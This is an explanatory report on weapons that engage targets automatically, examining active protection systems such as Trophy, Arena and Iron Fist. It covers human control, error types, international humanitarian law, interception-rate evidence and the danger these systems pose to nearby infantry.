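# Active protection systems and sensor-driven munitions: automatic target engagement already in use

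## What automatic target engagement means and how an engagement runs

In automatic target engagement, a weapon detects, selects and attacks a target without a human decision on that particular engagement. A person launches the weapon or switches it on, and its sensors and computer then determine whether, when and at what it fires. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades. The simplest is the landmine. Others include radar-guided guns that defend warships against missiles, active protection systems that shoot down rockets and missiles aimed at a tank, and shells that release sensor-fuzed submunitions, which are small munitions that scan the ground beneath them and fire only if their sensors detect a match for an armoured vehicle.

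Automatic target engagement does not depend on artificial intelligence. In its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once somebody has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Its examples include mines, sensor-fuzed munitions and active protection systems. Governments still had only a draft text on such weapons when their expert group in Geneva convened for its final session at the end of August 2026 (ICRC, 2026).

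*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found 154 military systems with some automatic targeting. In 50, the machine only advised and a person decided whether to shoot. Another 49 could attack without an operator's direct involvement, and most of those protected ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles. The rest were unarmed or could not be classified from public sources. The survey left out sensor-fuzed munitions because cataloguing guided munitions would have required a separate study, so the real number of systems with automatic targeting was higher.

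These weapons differ from an ordinary gun in what the user specifies. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper by a British organisation that scrutinises weapons policy, distinguishes a "where and when" from a "what". A gunner firing an ordinary shell picks a place and a moment, believing that the target will be there, while the user of an automatic weapon supplies a description of the target. The weapon carries a target profile, the stored set of sensor readings that it treats as a target, and attacks whatever produces those readings within its reach. As the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains, the vehicle or person that is hit triggers the strike, and the user does not know beforehand which vehicle or person it will be.

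### The five steps

An engagement has five steps: detect, classify, select, fire and assess. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun in service with the US Navy since 1980, performs all five. After its radar detects an object, its computer checks, according to SIPRI, whether the object is getting closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and whether its speed falls between lower and upper limits that the crew can adjust. An object that passes all three checks counts as a threat. If several pass at once, guns of this type generally select the most imminent threat. The gun then fires and assesses whether it has destroyed the target, both without input from the operator.

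Those checks don't identify whose object it is, so a friendly aircraft on the wrong course at the wrong speed would qualify as a target. Missile defences often carry equipment that sends out a query and listens for a friendly reply, but SIPRI found it uncommon on close-in guns. Operators of these guns instead enter the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and mark out zones where it is safe to shoot.

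Active protection systems also classify by speed and trajectory. Dean reports in *Active protection systems* that the Israeli Trophy system holds its fire to save ammunition if its tracking shows that the rocket will miss the vehicle. Other weapons combine or skip steps in the sequence. A pressure mine detects, classifies and selects its target in one step, when a weight, commonly anything above 10 kilograms, compresses a spring. A sensor-fuzed submunition has a single charge and cannot assess the result and try again, so somebody has to go and check the result.

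Designs differ most in how they classify objects. SIPRI dates target-recognition software to the 1970s and says it has worked on the same principle since, comparing sensor readings with stored templates to find a match. Such software usually identifies a tank by its shape and height, and a submarine by its sound. These fixed profiles are crude, but an engineer can read one and say what will trigger it. With machine learning, developers instead show the software many labelled examples, such as pictures of tanks and trucks, and it derives its own statistical rule, which nobody can simply read. Article 36 points out that objects that wrongly trigger such a rule may not resemble a target in any way that a person would notice. In 2017, SIPRI found machine learning used for target recognition only in experiments. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, expects machine learning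 to spread automatic attack to more kinds of target in more kinds of place.

### What people decide, and when

People make most of the choices in an automatic engagement early, when they decide where to send the weapon, when to switch it on and for how long, and which target profile to load. Sari, a professor of international law, compares this with how NATO staffs pick targets for any attack. They start with a large pool of candidates and narrow it. Analysts describe each candidate and test the intelligence behind it, reviewers confirm that it is a lawful target, planners rank it, and the crew positively identifies it before firing. For urgent targets, the staffs apply the same filters in a compressed sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. An automatic weapon takes over only the last part of this process, finding individual targets within a category that people have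 chosen, such as enemy tanks.

The choice of place therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a commander sends a one-shot weapon whose profile is the heat of a vehicle engine (the example comes from Article 36, the numbers are invented) into an area that holds three armoured vehicles and seven civilian trucks. All ten match the profile. If the weapon is equally likely to encounter any of them first, the chance that it attacks a military vehicle is three in ten, however good its sensor. If the trucks were not there, the same weapon could not attack a wrong vehicle. Time matters in a similar way. A submunition attacks within moments of release, while a mine may detonate years after its user decided to lay it.

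Once the weapon is active, a person may approve each shot. Under operator supervision, a person watches and can stop the weapon but does not approve individual shots. A weapon may also operate with neither approval nor supervision. Human Rights Watch calls these arrangements human in the loop, human on the loop and human out of the loop, and the terms have remained in use.

One weapon can offer every mode. The South Korean company DODAAM first designed its Super aEgis II gun turret to run the whole engagement by itself. Prospective customers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator must type a password to unlock the gun and then give the order to shoot. The company told reporters that every customer had chosen that mode by 2017.

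The labels can overstate how much control people have. An active protection system has a fraction of a second to stop a rocket, which SIPRI judged far too short for anyone to authorise or even supervise the shot. The crew can override the system or shut it down, but they have almost no say over what it does in a given instant. Once a sensor-fuzed submunition is released, no one approves or supervises its attack.

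A person can also approve an engagement without exercising any real judgement. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) gives the hypothetical example of someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information. Operators can make bad decisions even with good information. In July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Flight 655. By SIPRI's account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency, but the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, mistook it for a combat aircraft descending towards them.

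Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input before launch cannot replace control during use, so designers may have to build weapons that operate at human speed. That is reasonable for a gun turret guarding a fence, but an active protection system that waited for a person would be too slow to protect anyone. The human decision that matters for such a system is therefore whether to switch it on.

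### Four kinds of error

A missed target is a valid target that the weapon fails to engage or stop. A false alarm is a shot at something that is not a valid target, or a warning about it if the system only warns. A dud is a munition that fails to explode as designed and remains as a hazard. Harm to bystanders from a correct shot occurs when the weapon picks the right target and works as intended, but its blast or fragments hurt someone nearby.

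A single success rate hides the difference. Here are three invented weapons with 100 engagements each, every engagement counted in one row only.

| Outcome | Weapon A | Weapon B | Weapon C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a valid target, nobody else hurt | 90 | 90 | 78 |
| Hit a valid target, bystander hurt | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Missed target | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| False alarm | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Dud | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 |

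Each weapon hit its target 90 times, so a seller could truthfully advertise a 90 per cent success rate for all three. Weapon A would have let nine rockets through to a tank crew relying on it. Weapon B fired at eight things it should have left alone. Weapon C never picked a wrong target, but it hurt a bystander in 12 of its 90 successes and left six unexploded munitions on the ground.

Testing can make the comparison more misleading. On a range with only valid targets, weapon B has no chance to make its eight wrong shots, so its score rises to 90 out of 92, about 98 per cent, the best of the three. That score is accurate for the range but is a poor guide to how the weapon would perform on a road with traffic. SIPRI cites a review that found target-recognition software reliable in good weather against an uncluttered background, but with significantly more false detections in worse weather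 or against a cluttered background.

Designers can also trade one kind of error for another. According to Article 36, a narrow target profile misses real targets whose readings do not match it closely enough, while a crude one matches things that nobody meant to attack. Which error is worse depends on the weapon's job. If an active protection system misses a rocket, the tank's crew may die, but for a submunition, missing a real target may be less harmful than hitting a bus.

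### Whom the law binds

International humanitarian law imposes three basic duties on anyone who attacks. Distinction requires directing attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require doing everything feasible to check the target, choosing the weapon and method that will spare civilians most, and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. These duties also apply to defensive fire, because the treaty definition of attacks that the ICRC cites covers acts of violence "whether in offence or in defence". A tank's interceptor therefore falls under the same rules as a shell.

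Each duty requires a judgement about the situation. In the ICRC's example, a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only while the army uses it that way. A target profile based on shape and heat does not show whether that use has ended, and it cannot be used to weigh a probable death against a military gain. The rules are also addressed to people. Some refer to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a state can obey the law only through what its people do. For that reason the ICRC objects to talk of a weapon making a "decision". The person who decided to launch it remains accountable for whether the attack was lawful.

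The judgement is easier for targets such as incoming missiles and battle tanks. They are military objectives by their nature, and their status will seldom change between the weapon's activation and its strike. The ICRC finds that armed forces mostly use automatic weapons against targets like these, in places without civilians. This helps a good deal with distinction, but less with proportionality if people are standing beside a tank when its defences fire.

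Lawyers disagree about when the user must finish checking the target. The ICRC holds that the user must do so before activation, by assessing every strike the weapon might make over the whole area and time it is active. Sari replies that the duty to verify concerns the particular object about to be hit. He divides the duty into gathering information, testing its reliability, deciding the object's legal status, and confirming that the object under attack is the one the attacker checked. With an automatic weapon, nobody can confirm this last point beforehand because nobody yet knows which object the weapon will hit, so Sari concludes that the user cannot fully fulfill the duty at activation.

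If Sari is right, the weapon's own sensors do some of the checking, and the false-alarm rate of a target profile becomes a legal question as well as a technical one. On the ICRC's reading, the burden stays with the user, who has to limit the weapon to a small area, a short time and plainly military targets, or leave it switched off.

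## Trophy: intercepting rockets and missiles fired at a tank

Trophy, made by the Israeli company Rafael Advanced Defense Systems, intercepts rockets and missiles fired at armoured vehicles. These targets are about as clearly military as any, and Trophy has seen more combat than any other active protection system. That should give it a clearer public record than other automatic weapons, but nobody outside a few armies and companies knows how often it fails.

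Israel's need for such a system became pressing after the 2006 war in Lebanon, in which Hezbollah repeatedly hit Merkava tanks with anti-tank missiles, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anti-tank missile defense system stops attack on IDF tank*. Adding armour was unattractive because the tanks already weighed about 70 tons. Trophy instead exploits a weakness in the shaped-charge warheads of weapons that infantry can carry. These warheads use explosive to drive a thin jet of metal through armour, and the jet forms properly only if the warhead goes off intact and at the right distance. Solid shells fired by other tanks contain no explosive to disrupt and fly much faster. Breaking Defense's *Trophy APS*, from March 2018, reported that active protection systems of the time could not stop them.

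### One interception, step by step

Four flat radar panels around the turret cover 360 degrees. They are Doppler radars, which measure an object's speed from the change in frequency of its echo. The computer has to discard most of what they detect so that bullets and birds don't set off the system.

The computer calculates a suspicious object's path from successive radar readings. If the object looks like a real threat, the system warns the crew and nearby vehicles. It fires only if the predicted path also ends at the vehicle. A rocket that will pass overhead therefore triggers an alarm but no shot, which also avoids endangering people nearby with an unnecessary interception.

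If a rocket is on course to hit the tank, Trophy turns one of its two rotating launchers towards it and fires a plate of explosively formed penetrators, metal slugs that an explosive charge shapes and throws. A mechanical arm then loads a fresh plate (Lappin, *Rafael announces Trophy APS upgrade to counter higher threats*). A Rafael official told Breaking Defense that the system fires a few penetrators into a very small area, aimed at a chosen point on the warhead. He called this "a sniper shot" and rejected the comparison to buckshot, which The Jerusalem Post has made.

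Trophy is designed to wreck the warhead before it can work. In most cases the warhead does not even explode, according to *TROPHY Active Protection and Hostile Fire Detection System for Armored Vehicles* (2019), a datasheet from Leonardo DRS, Rafael's American partner. Some test videos do show a fireball, so at least part of the explosive sometimes goes off. Either way, debris keeps flying towards the tank and the armour has to absorb it, which is easier on an Abrams than on a light vehicle. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, concluded in *Active Protection System (APS) for Abrams and Bradley* that the Bradley, which has thinner armour, would need a more efficient interception than Trophy's to keep fragments from piercing its hull.

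Trophy also follows the same track backwards to find where the shot came from. It sends this location to the crew and, over the radio network, to other vehicles in the formation. Rafael's official considered this half the point of the system, since an enemy who fires at a tank that only defends itself will keep firing.

### What the crew sets

The crew decides whether Trophy is on. It can also define zones for the system to protect and safety zones for friendly troops on the ground. Leonardo DRS says these settings let the crew adapt Trophy to different kinds of operation. The crew's choices resemble the limits of place and time that the ICRC wants users to impose, except that the area moves with the tank.

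Once Trophy is on, it determines whether an echo is a rocket, whether it will hit, which launcher should turn and when it should fire, without any input from the crew. Two accounts of the first combat interception, in March 2011, describe the crew working out afterwards what the system had done. In an army account carried by DefenceTalk, an Israeli officer said the soldiers "were not even sure an anti-tank missile had been fired at them". A Rafael manager later gave the news agency JNS a more dramatic version, carried by World Israel News, in which the soldiers tell one another that they ought to be dead.

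People become involved again when the crew fires back. Trophy computes the point where someone launched the weapon seconds earlier, but the crew cannot tell from that location who is there now or who lives in the building. Unlike Trophy's own shot, which destroys a missile in the air, the return shot may hit a house, and the crew has very little time to meet its duties of distinction and proportionality.

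### Is there really no time for a human?

Defenders of systems like Trophy usually argue that a person would be too slow. Dividing the distance a rocket or missile travels by its speed gives the time available, which allows a rough test of this claim. The table below assumes constant speeds. Its last column subtracts three seconds, the time assumed for a person to notice an alarm, understand it and press a button.

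| Shot | Assumed speed | Distance | Flight time | Left after a 3-second human decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grenade | 200 m/s | 150 m | 0.75 s | none |
| Missile, short range | 250 m/s | 500 m | 2 s | none |
| Missile, medium range | 250 m/s | 2,000 m | 8 s | 5 s |
| Missile, long range | 250 m/s | 5,000 m | 20 s | 17 s |

The claim is true for the grenade. Even someone who reacted in one second would be too late, and a reaction time of a quarter of a second would use up a third of the flight before the launcher began to turn. By the same arithmetic, the claim is false for a missile fired from 2,000 metres. The longest shot in the table is realistic, since StrategyPage's *APS Stops An ATGM In Gaza* (2011) gives the Russian Kornet, a laser-guided missile, a range of 5,000 metres.

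Eight seconds is the maximum, and it assumes that the radar detects the missile at launch and recognises it at once. If the radar recognises the missile only when it is 500 metres away, two seconds remain. The crew may also be driving, shooting or dealing with a second missile from the other side.

The kind of human control also matters. If Trophy needed approval for each shot, a distracted crew would die because nobody answered. A veto is safer, since the system fires unless somebody stops it. The burst of penetrators works only at short range, so the launcher has to wait until the missile is close anyway, and most of the eight seconds would pass before the system was ready to fire. The crew could use that time to stop a shot because a soldier was standing in front of the launcher. With the hatches closed, they could do much less to judge whether the object is a missile, because they would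 have nothing better than the radar to go on.

The lack of time justifies automatic fire against short-range shots, but at long range the designer has a choice. Rafael could in principle let the crew veto an interception whenever the flight time was long enough. This would complicate the crew's drill, and pressing the wrong button could get them killed.

Marketing figures give only a rough idea of Trophy's reaction time. Großwald's *Leopard 2 A7A1 MBT Upgraded with APS Trophy Missile Defense* describes Trophy as intercepting missiles "within milliseconds". Military Machine, an enthusiasts' website, puts the time from detection to firing at under a tenth of a second. That would leave a useful margin, since the grenade in the table travels 20 metres in a tenth of a second, compared with one metre in five milliseconds. Trophy has to take several radar readings and physically turn a launcher,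 so "milliseconds" can at most describe the last part of the engagement.

### The combat record

The Israeli army declared Trophy operational in August 2009 and began equipping a tank battalion with it. In January 2011, after a Kornet missile hit a Merkava tank on the Gaza border, the army moved tanks with Trophy there, according to Defense Update's *Merkava 4 Equipped with Trophy Defeats an RPG* (2011). The Israel Ministry of Defense dates Trophy's operational use from 2011.

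The first interception came on 1 March 2011, near the border fence. According to J. Weekly, Palestinian militants said they had fired a rocket-propelled grenade at a tank, and the Israeli military said Trophy had stopped the rocket. Reuters' *New defence system stops rocket strike on Israeli tank* (2011) also reports a grenade. Defense Media Network's *Trophy armor protection system is successfully combat-tested* instead identifies the weapon as a Kornet and reports that its crew knew a hit would probably destroy the tank. The militants' own statement makes the grenade more likely. The two weapons make very different demands on the system, and because writers disagreed about what Trophy stopped in its most famous engagement, a breakdown of thousands of later engagements by type of weapon deserves some suspicion. StrategyPage reported a second interception the same month, this time of a guided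 missile, "possibly" a Kornet.

*New Trophy deal expands defensive suite's Leopard 2 A8 tank user base* (Greenberg, 2026) reports the Israeli military's statement that Trophy intercepted thousands of Kornets and rocket-propelled grenades in the war that began in October 2023, at an estimated rate of 85 per cent. This is the most informative public combat figure because it includes failures. If "thousands" means 3,000, an 85 per cent rate implies about 3,530 shots, of which about 530 got through. But the estimate comes from the system's user, which has a strong reason to want enemies to think their missiles are useless. The 85 per cent also has no stated denominator.

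Military Machine and other sources also give a total of 5,400 interceptions, but the figure's origin is unclear. Even if it is correct, the success rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts. The rate would be about 95 per cent if there were 5,700 attempts, but 50 per cent if there were 10,800.

Knowing the number of shots would help, but only together with a rule for which shots to include. Suppose that gunners fire 1,000 rockets and missiles at tanks with Trophy (every figure here is invented). Of these, 300 would miss anyway, and the system rightly holds its fire. Of the 700 on course to hit, the radar fails to pick up 50, and 50 more arrive while the system is off or out of ammunition. Trophy engages the remaining 600 and stops 540. The same war then yields three honest success rates:

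| What the rate measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success of an engagement once it starts | 540 of 600 | 90% |
| Share of dangerous shots that Trophy stops | 540 of 700 | 77% |
| Share of all shots that fail to hit the tank | 840 of 1,000 | 84% |

A tank crew should care most about the middle row, but it is also the hardest to calculate. The system's log has no record of a missile that its radar never detected, so someone has to examine damaged tanks during the war to work out what hit them.

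Even less public information is available on false alarms. Leonardo DRS claims an "extremely low false alarm rate" but gives no number. Hirado.hu, a Hungarian news site, reported in June 2026 that Trophy had run for more than two million hours in combat and training, by Rafael's figures. Over two million hours, one needless shot per 10,000 hours would add up to 200 shots, while one per million hours would add up to two. Either rate could be described as "extremely low", but the difference matters for the safety of people walking beside the tank.

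Petrov (2023) describes Rafael's Othello optical sensors, which can check the radars' readings and discount anomalies, lowering the chance of a false alert. They can also replace the radars, so a tank can keep its protection on without giving off a radio signal, which removes one reason for a crew to switch the system off.

### What the American tests found

The United States Army tested Trophy on the Abrams from 2017. Breaking Defense wrote in 2018 that testers in these trials had fired at a tank with Trophy "48 times without a kill". This figure does not show how many shots Trophy intercepted, because a tank can also survive if the shot misses or if the armour withstands the hit after an interception fails.

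The shots almost certainly belong to the first phase of testing, which ended in September 2017, and the official account of that phase is much less positive. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which reports on the armed services' tests, found that Trophy could intercept two of the three classes of threat in the trial. The range conditions were benign and the scenarios simple, and testers fired most of the shots at a bare hull and turret. DOT&E concluded that it could not assess the system's performance with confidence. According to Defense Daily, the report also said that contractors had imposed limits on the tests and disclosed unexpected weaknesses, so "it is reasonable to assume that any performance reporting from Phase 1 is optimistic". An Army spokeswoman replied that Trophy had performed as anticipated and that "the tank was protected from all the incoming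 threats". She said the Army had used a stripped-down tank because it feared losing a working one.

Both statements can be true, because the Army was talking about the tank and DOT&E mainly about the interceptor. But even if all 48 shots were valid tests and all 48 succeeded, a system that failed 6 per cent of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of producing the same result (0.94^48 ≈ 0.05). The trial therefore could not rule out a failure rate of about 6 per cent, and it could not show how Trophy would perform in conditions that the testers did not try.

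Later test phases were more demanding. The second, which ended in September 2019, included 62 live-fire tests, some with rain, concrete walls or a cluttered background, according to DOT&E. The testers fired only inert, unguided threats at working tanks and kept nearly all the live warheads for the shell of a tank, powered by a generator. In a separate exercise at Fort Bliss in Texas, a tank platoon manoeuvred and did its gunnery with Trophy fitted, and testers then fired four inert grenades to check whether the system had kept its calibration. Testers could not simulate who would have been hit in the exercise, so crews could not work out tactics for fighting with Trophy. This was a serious gap because people control Trophy by deciding when to switch it on and how to set its zones.

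The third phase, in 2022, added 39 live-fire tests with gunfire, nearby vehicles and turning turrets, bringing the total for the second and third phases to 101. DOT&E considered the testing adequate and reported that Trophy stopped most of the incoming threats. The following year, DOT&E's *Abrams M1A2 System Enhancement Packages (SEPs) and Active Protection System (APS)* judged the system effective, "with exceptions for certain range conditions and engagement profiles". The exceptions and the percentages of threats stopped are classified.

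It is also unclear what success rate the Army would have accepted. It bought Trophy through an urgent release, without writing official requirements for what the system had to do. DOT&E's *Abrams M1A2 System Enhancement Package version 3 (SEPv3) Tank* criticized the effect of this on test planning and on the assessment of whether the system was good enough. A year earlier, DOT&E had noted that the initial test plan for the newest Abrams left out relevant threats that American intelligence agencies had identified. That omission matters more than the number of shots, since a high success rate against a narrow set of weapons may not carry over to the weapons an enemy has.

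DOT&E put the weight Trophy adds to the tank at about 5,000 pounds (2.3 tonnes) in most of its reports, but at 8,600 pounds (3.9 tonnes) in the 2019 one. The datasheet lists the system itself at 820 kilograms. With Trophy and a full combat load, the newest Abrams became too heavy for the Army's recovery vehicle. Trophy also replaced explosive armour tiles on parts of the tank. The Army already knew how those tiles performed, and after the first phase DOT&E wanted proof that the change was worthwhile.

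Germany's trials produced the only other public interception rate from tests. The defence publisher Janes reported that the Israeli defence ministry announced a rate of over 90 per cent after firings in 2021 with Trophy on a Leopard 2 tank. The tank's manufacturer said that the acceptance test included a scenario the German ministry had not revealed beforehand, which makes the result more credible. The announcement did not give the number of shots, and 90 interceptions in 100 shots would be much stronger evidence than nine in ten.

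### Attack from above, and drones

Rafael designed the first version of Trophy against conventional anti-tank weapons, which fly more or less level, and Lappin notes that it was not meant for threats from higher up. Those threats now include missiles that climb and then dive on a tank's thin roof, such as the Iranian-made Almas that Hezbollah uses, and small drones that drop a warhead or carry one into the vehicle. Leonardo DRS advertised "high-angle elevation coverage" as early as 2019, but some Israeli battalions evidently did not rely on it, because they welded or bolted cages over the turrets of their Merkavas for the fighting in Gaza.

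Steep attack angles are difficult because both the radar and the launcher have to reach upwards. Drones are also hard to recognise. Dean notes that they are small, slow and agile, and give a weak radar echo. Each of these traits interferes with a step in the engagement described above. A filter that rejects birds will tend to reject drones that fly like them. The test of whether an object will hit the tank works best on a rocket, which cannot be steered in flight. An operator can steer a drone past the tank and bring it back, so a prediction may be wrong a second later.

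About a year into the Gaza war, Rafael sources told Lappin that the company had improved Trophy's ability to detect and intercept drones and diving missiles, but declined to explain how. In June 2026, at the Eurosatory arms fair in Paris, EuroTrophy, the joint venture that sells the system in Europe, showed a version with drone defences on a concept model of the Leopard 2. Prus describes two main changes in *EuroTrophy presents Trophy active protection system configuration with drone defence features*.

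The classic system's radar works in the S band, at wavelengths of roughly 10 centimetres, and the new option works in the X band, at roughly 3. EuroTrophy presents the X-band radar as better at tracking many slow objects, and the physics supports this. The Doppler shift of an echo is twice the object's speed divided by the wavelength, so a drone approaching at 10 metres per second produces a shift of 200 hertz in the S band and about 670 hertz in the X band. The larger shift makes the drone easier to separate from the ground, trees and buildings, which hardly shift the echo at all. A grenade at 200 metres per second produces a shift of 4,000 hertz even in the S band. A shorter wavelength also allows a narrower beam from an antenna of the same size.

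The other change is to the weapons. Two blocks at the rear of the turret hold eight small interceptor drones, and Trophy can also send target data to a remotely controlled gun. The choice of weapon depends on how Trophy classifies the target, with penetrators used against a grenade and an interceptor drone against a threat from the air. Classification now determines which weapon to fire as well as whether to fire, so an error can do harm in more ways. An interceptor drone that chases the wrong object also travels much farther from the tank than a burst of penetrators.

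Slow targets also weaken the argument that there is no time for human approval. A drone detected at 300 metres and approaching at 30 metres per second takes 10 seconds to arrive, longer than the missile fired from 2,000 metres. A person could often approve that shot, or at least veto it. Prus does not mention such a step. The strongest reason to leave it out would be a swarm, where the crew would have to judge a dozen drones in those 10 seconds.

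Rafael also advertises artificial intelligence in the system. Egozi, in *AI Supercharges Rafael’s TROPHY Active Protection System*, reports that the company uses it in detection, classification and the decision to fire, and that it merges data from several sensors and shortens the time between detection and interception. The article relies on the company and unnamed sources and contains no test results. If "AI" here means a classifier trained on examples, it could plausibly tell a drone from a pigeon better than a fixed speed threshold could, but its decisions would be harder to explain after an accident than those of a rule that fires at anything above a certain speed on a certain course.

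In the summer of 2026, without waiting for the upgrades, soldiers of the German army's 45th Tank Brigade in Lithuania began trying out nets and cages against drones on their vehicles. The army tolerates them as long as nobody tampers with the armour, and it plans to choose the best designs for industrial production, according to 24tv.ua's *Досвід України переймає Бундесвер*. By November the brigade was building cages, the soldiers' own idea, over Leopard 2A7A1 tanks that already carried Trophy, as Centrum.cz's *Klece proti dronům* reported. Cages may stop a drone or set it off early, but they make a vehicle bulkier and easier to spot, so crews would probably not bother with them if they trusted their current version of Trophy to deal with drones.

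### Who has it

Trophy is now close to standard equipment on new Western tanks. Dean, in an article sponsored by Rafael, gives the maker's figure of more than 1,800 systems sold by October 2026, while hirado.hu had reported four months earlier that over 2,000 vehicles were fitted with it. The figures don't match, but either one shows that the system has spread far beyond the Gaza border. The largest recent order came in January 2026, when the maker of the Leopard signed a single contract for systems for four countries. Fiorenza, in *EuroTrophy to supply APS for European Leopard 2A8 MBTs*, puts its value at 330 million euros, and Greenberg puts it at 300 million.

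| Country | Vehicle | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Merkava Mk 4 tank, Namer troop carrier | On all new vehicles |
| United States | M1A2 Abrams | Four brigade sets, normally in storage |
| Germany | Leopard 2A7A1 and 2A8 | Fitted to the 2A7A1; 123 sets ordered for the 2A8 |
| Norway | Leopard 2A8 | Fitted |
| Croatia, Czech Republic, Lithuania, Netherlands | Leopard 2A8 | Ordered in January 2026 |
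| United Kingdom | Challenger 3 | Planned for part of the fleet |

The US Army has bought enough Trophy kits for four armoured brigades, but it keeps them for war and does not normally mount them. American crews therefore get little everyday experience with a system whose settings they would have to choose under fire, whereas Israeli crews have had it on their tanks for 15 years.

Trophy is now being adapted for lighter vehicles. In 2025 EuroTrophy moved a system from a Leopard 2 to a Boxer, a wheeled armoured vehicle. The installation took two weeks after eight months of design work, according to the company's managing director (Fiorenza, *Boxer fitted with Leopard 2 Trophy APS*). On such a vehicle, debris from a successful interception hits thinner armour, a concern DOT&E raised about the Bradley.

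Germany is Trophy's biggest European customer. *Abstandsaktive Hardkill-Schutzsysteme* (hartpunkt, 2026), a September article on the Bundeswehr's thinking, describes active protection as a key to the survival of combat vehicles because it acts before a threat reaches the armour. The Bundeswehr also had to defend buying tanks at all in an age of cheap drones. General Carsten Breuer, its highest-ranking soldier, answered that the choice was not between tanks and drones and that the army wanted "tanks with drones" (dts Nachrichtenagentur, 2026, *Breuer verteidigt Aufrüstungsstrategie der Bundeswehr gegen Kritik*). He also described a modern tank as a networked sensor platform that steers drones and collects and distributes data. He did not mention Trophy, but his argument depends on protection of that kind, because a tank can do none of this once a drone costing a few hundred euros has burned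 it out.

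## Drozd, Arena and Iron Fist: other designs and the danger to people near the vehicle

A hard-kill system must direct enough energy at a rocket to wreck it, and some of that energy always goes past the rocket. Trophy fires a tight burst of penetrators outwards. Other designers have used clouds of fragments, blast, or charges fixed to the vehicle, and each choice splits the danger differently between the crew and people on foot nearby.

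### Drozd and Arena

Most histories count the Soviet Drozd ("thrush") as the first active protection system to enter service. The KBP design bureau developed it in 1977 and 1978. Its radar worked at 24.5 gigahertz, and its computer reacted only to objects approaching at between 70 and 700 metres per second. Those speeds correspond to Doppler shifts of about 11 to 114 kilohertz, so the electronics could ignore everything outside that band. The designers set the upper limit to exclude small-arms fire and other fast projectiles. The lower limit would have excluded birds and today's small attack drones.

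Drozd's interceptors were rockets with fragmentation warheads, in tubes on both sides of the turret. They pointed forwards and covered only about 60 degrees. To cover another direction, the crew had to turn the turret, and the gun with it. Soviet naval infantry had the system on T-55 tanks. Some accounts credit it with stopping about 80 per cent of rocket-propelled grenades in Afghanistan, but do not give the number of grenades. The same accounts describe the danger to soldiers on foot as unacceptably high.

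Arena, which the KBM bureau in Kolomna designed in 1993, covers every direction except a gap at the rear. It weighs 1.1 tonnes. A Doppler radar sits on the turret roof, with a ring of munitions around the turret below it. When a rocket comes close, one munition flies up and outwards, bursts, and drives its fragments down onto the rocket. Fragments aimed at the ground don't travel far, which is an improvement on Drozd, but anyone standing underneath is in serious danger. The published danger zone for accompanying infantry was 20 to 30 metres. On a street 15 metres wide, that zone fills the full width for roughly 40 to 60 metres.

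Infantry walk beside tanks to check the windows and ditches that the crew can't see, and to deal with anyone carrying a rocket launcher. If they have to stay 30 metres away, the tank gains an interceptor but loses some of that protection.

Russia has since put an updated version, Arena-M, on the T-90M tank, and the first tanks fitted with it appeared in February 2025. According to Militarnyi's *Russia Working to Increase Number of Interceptor Munitions in Arena-M*, from August 2026, Russia has begun work on raising the number of interceptors from 12 to 36, due to finish by early 2027. The report's only source, the tank historian Andrii Tarasenko, doubts that the plan can work as described. He says the munitions fit only on the turret, because the rotating contacts between turret and hull can't carry the data that munitions on the hull would need. A wider turret would stop the engine cover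 from opening. The present munition also needs a large propellant charge to reach a missile in time, and heavy welded brackets to take the recoil.

Tarasenko proposes a smaller munition for drones, because engineers developed the existing one in the 1990s mainly to stop guided missiles and it is excessive for a slow drone. A smaller charge should also have a smaller danger zone, which would probably make it safer for people on foot. But a tank may face a rocket once in a battle and drones all day, so a system that engages drones will fire far more often while soldiers are nearby.

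### Blast at a distance, or a charge at the hull

Iron Fist comes from the Israeli company IMI Systems, which Elbit Systems later acquired. On most vehicles it has two rotating launchers with two interceptors each, and radars and infrared cameras find the targets. According to Dean, the sensors can detect targets up to 1.5 kilometres away. The interceptor is a small grenade that flies towards the threat and explodes beside it. Against a rocket or missile, the explosion destroys the weapon or pushes it aside.

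A heavier version of Iron Fist also works against the solid darts that tanks fire. The blast tips the dart so that it strikes at a bad angle. Elbit claims that this cuts the dart's nominal penetration by up to 90 per cent, according to EDR Magazine's *Elbit Systems Iron Fist*. The vehicle's armour still has to stop the weakened dart, so EDR Magazine assigns this ability to the version for tanks and heavy infantry vehicles and says the light version does not take such darts into account. The Bradley, an American troop carrier with a cannon, has the light version. Defence24's *The US Army is gearing up against drones* lists tank darts among the threats that the Bradley's Iron Fist protects against, which probably overstates what the light version can do.

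Sources disagree about whether the Iron Fist grenade works by blast or by fragments. Elbit Systems' product page, *Iron Fist*, calls it a "blast interceptor", while TWZ's *Iron Fist Active Protection System For Armor Can Shoot Down Drones* describes a high-explosive fragmentation warhead. The difference matters a great deal to a soldier 25 metres away. Pressure from a small explosion drops steeply within the first few metres, while fragments thin out only with the square of the distance, and each one stays dangerous much farther out. If a burst put ten fragments into a person at 5 metres (an invented number), it would still put an average of 0.4 into a person at 25 metres. However, even a pure blast weapon produces some fragments, both from its own casing and from the rocket it destroys.

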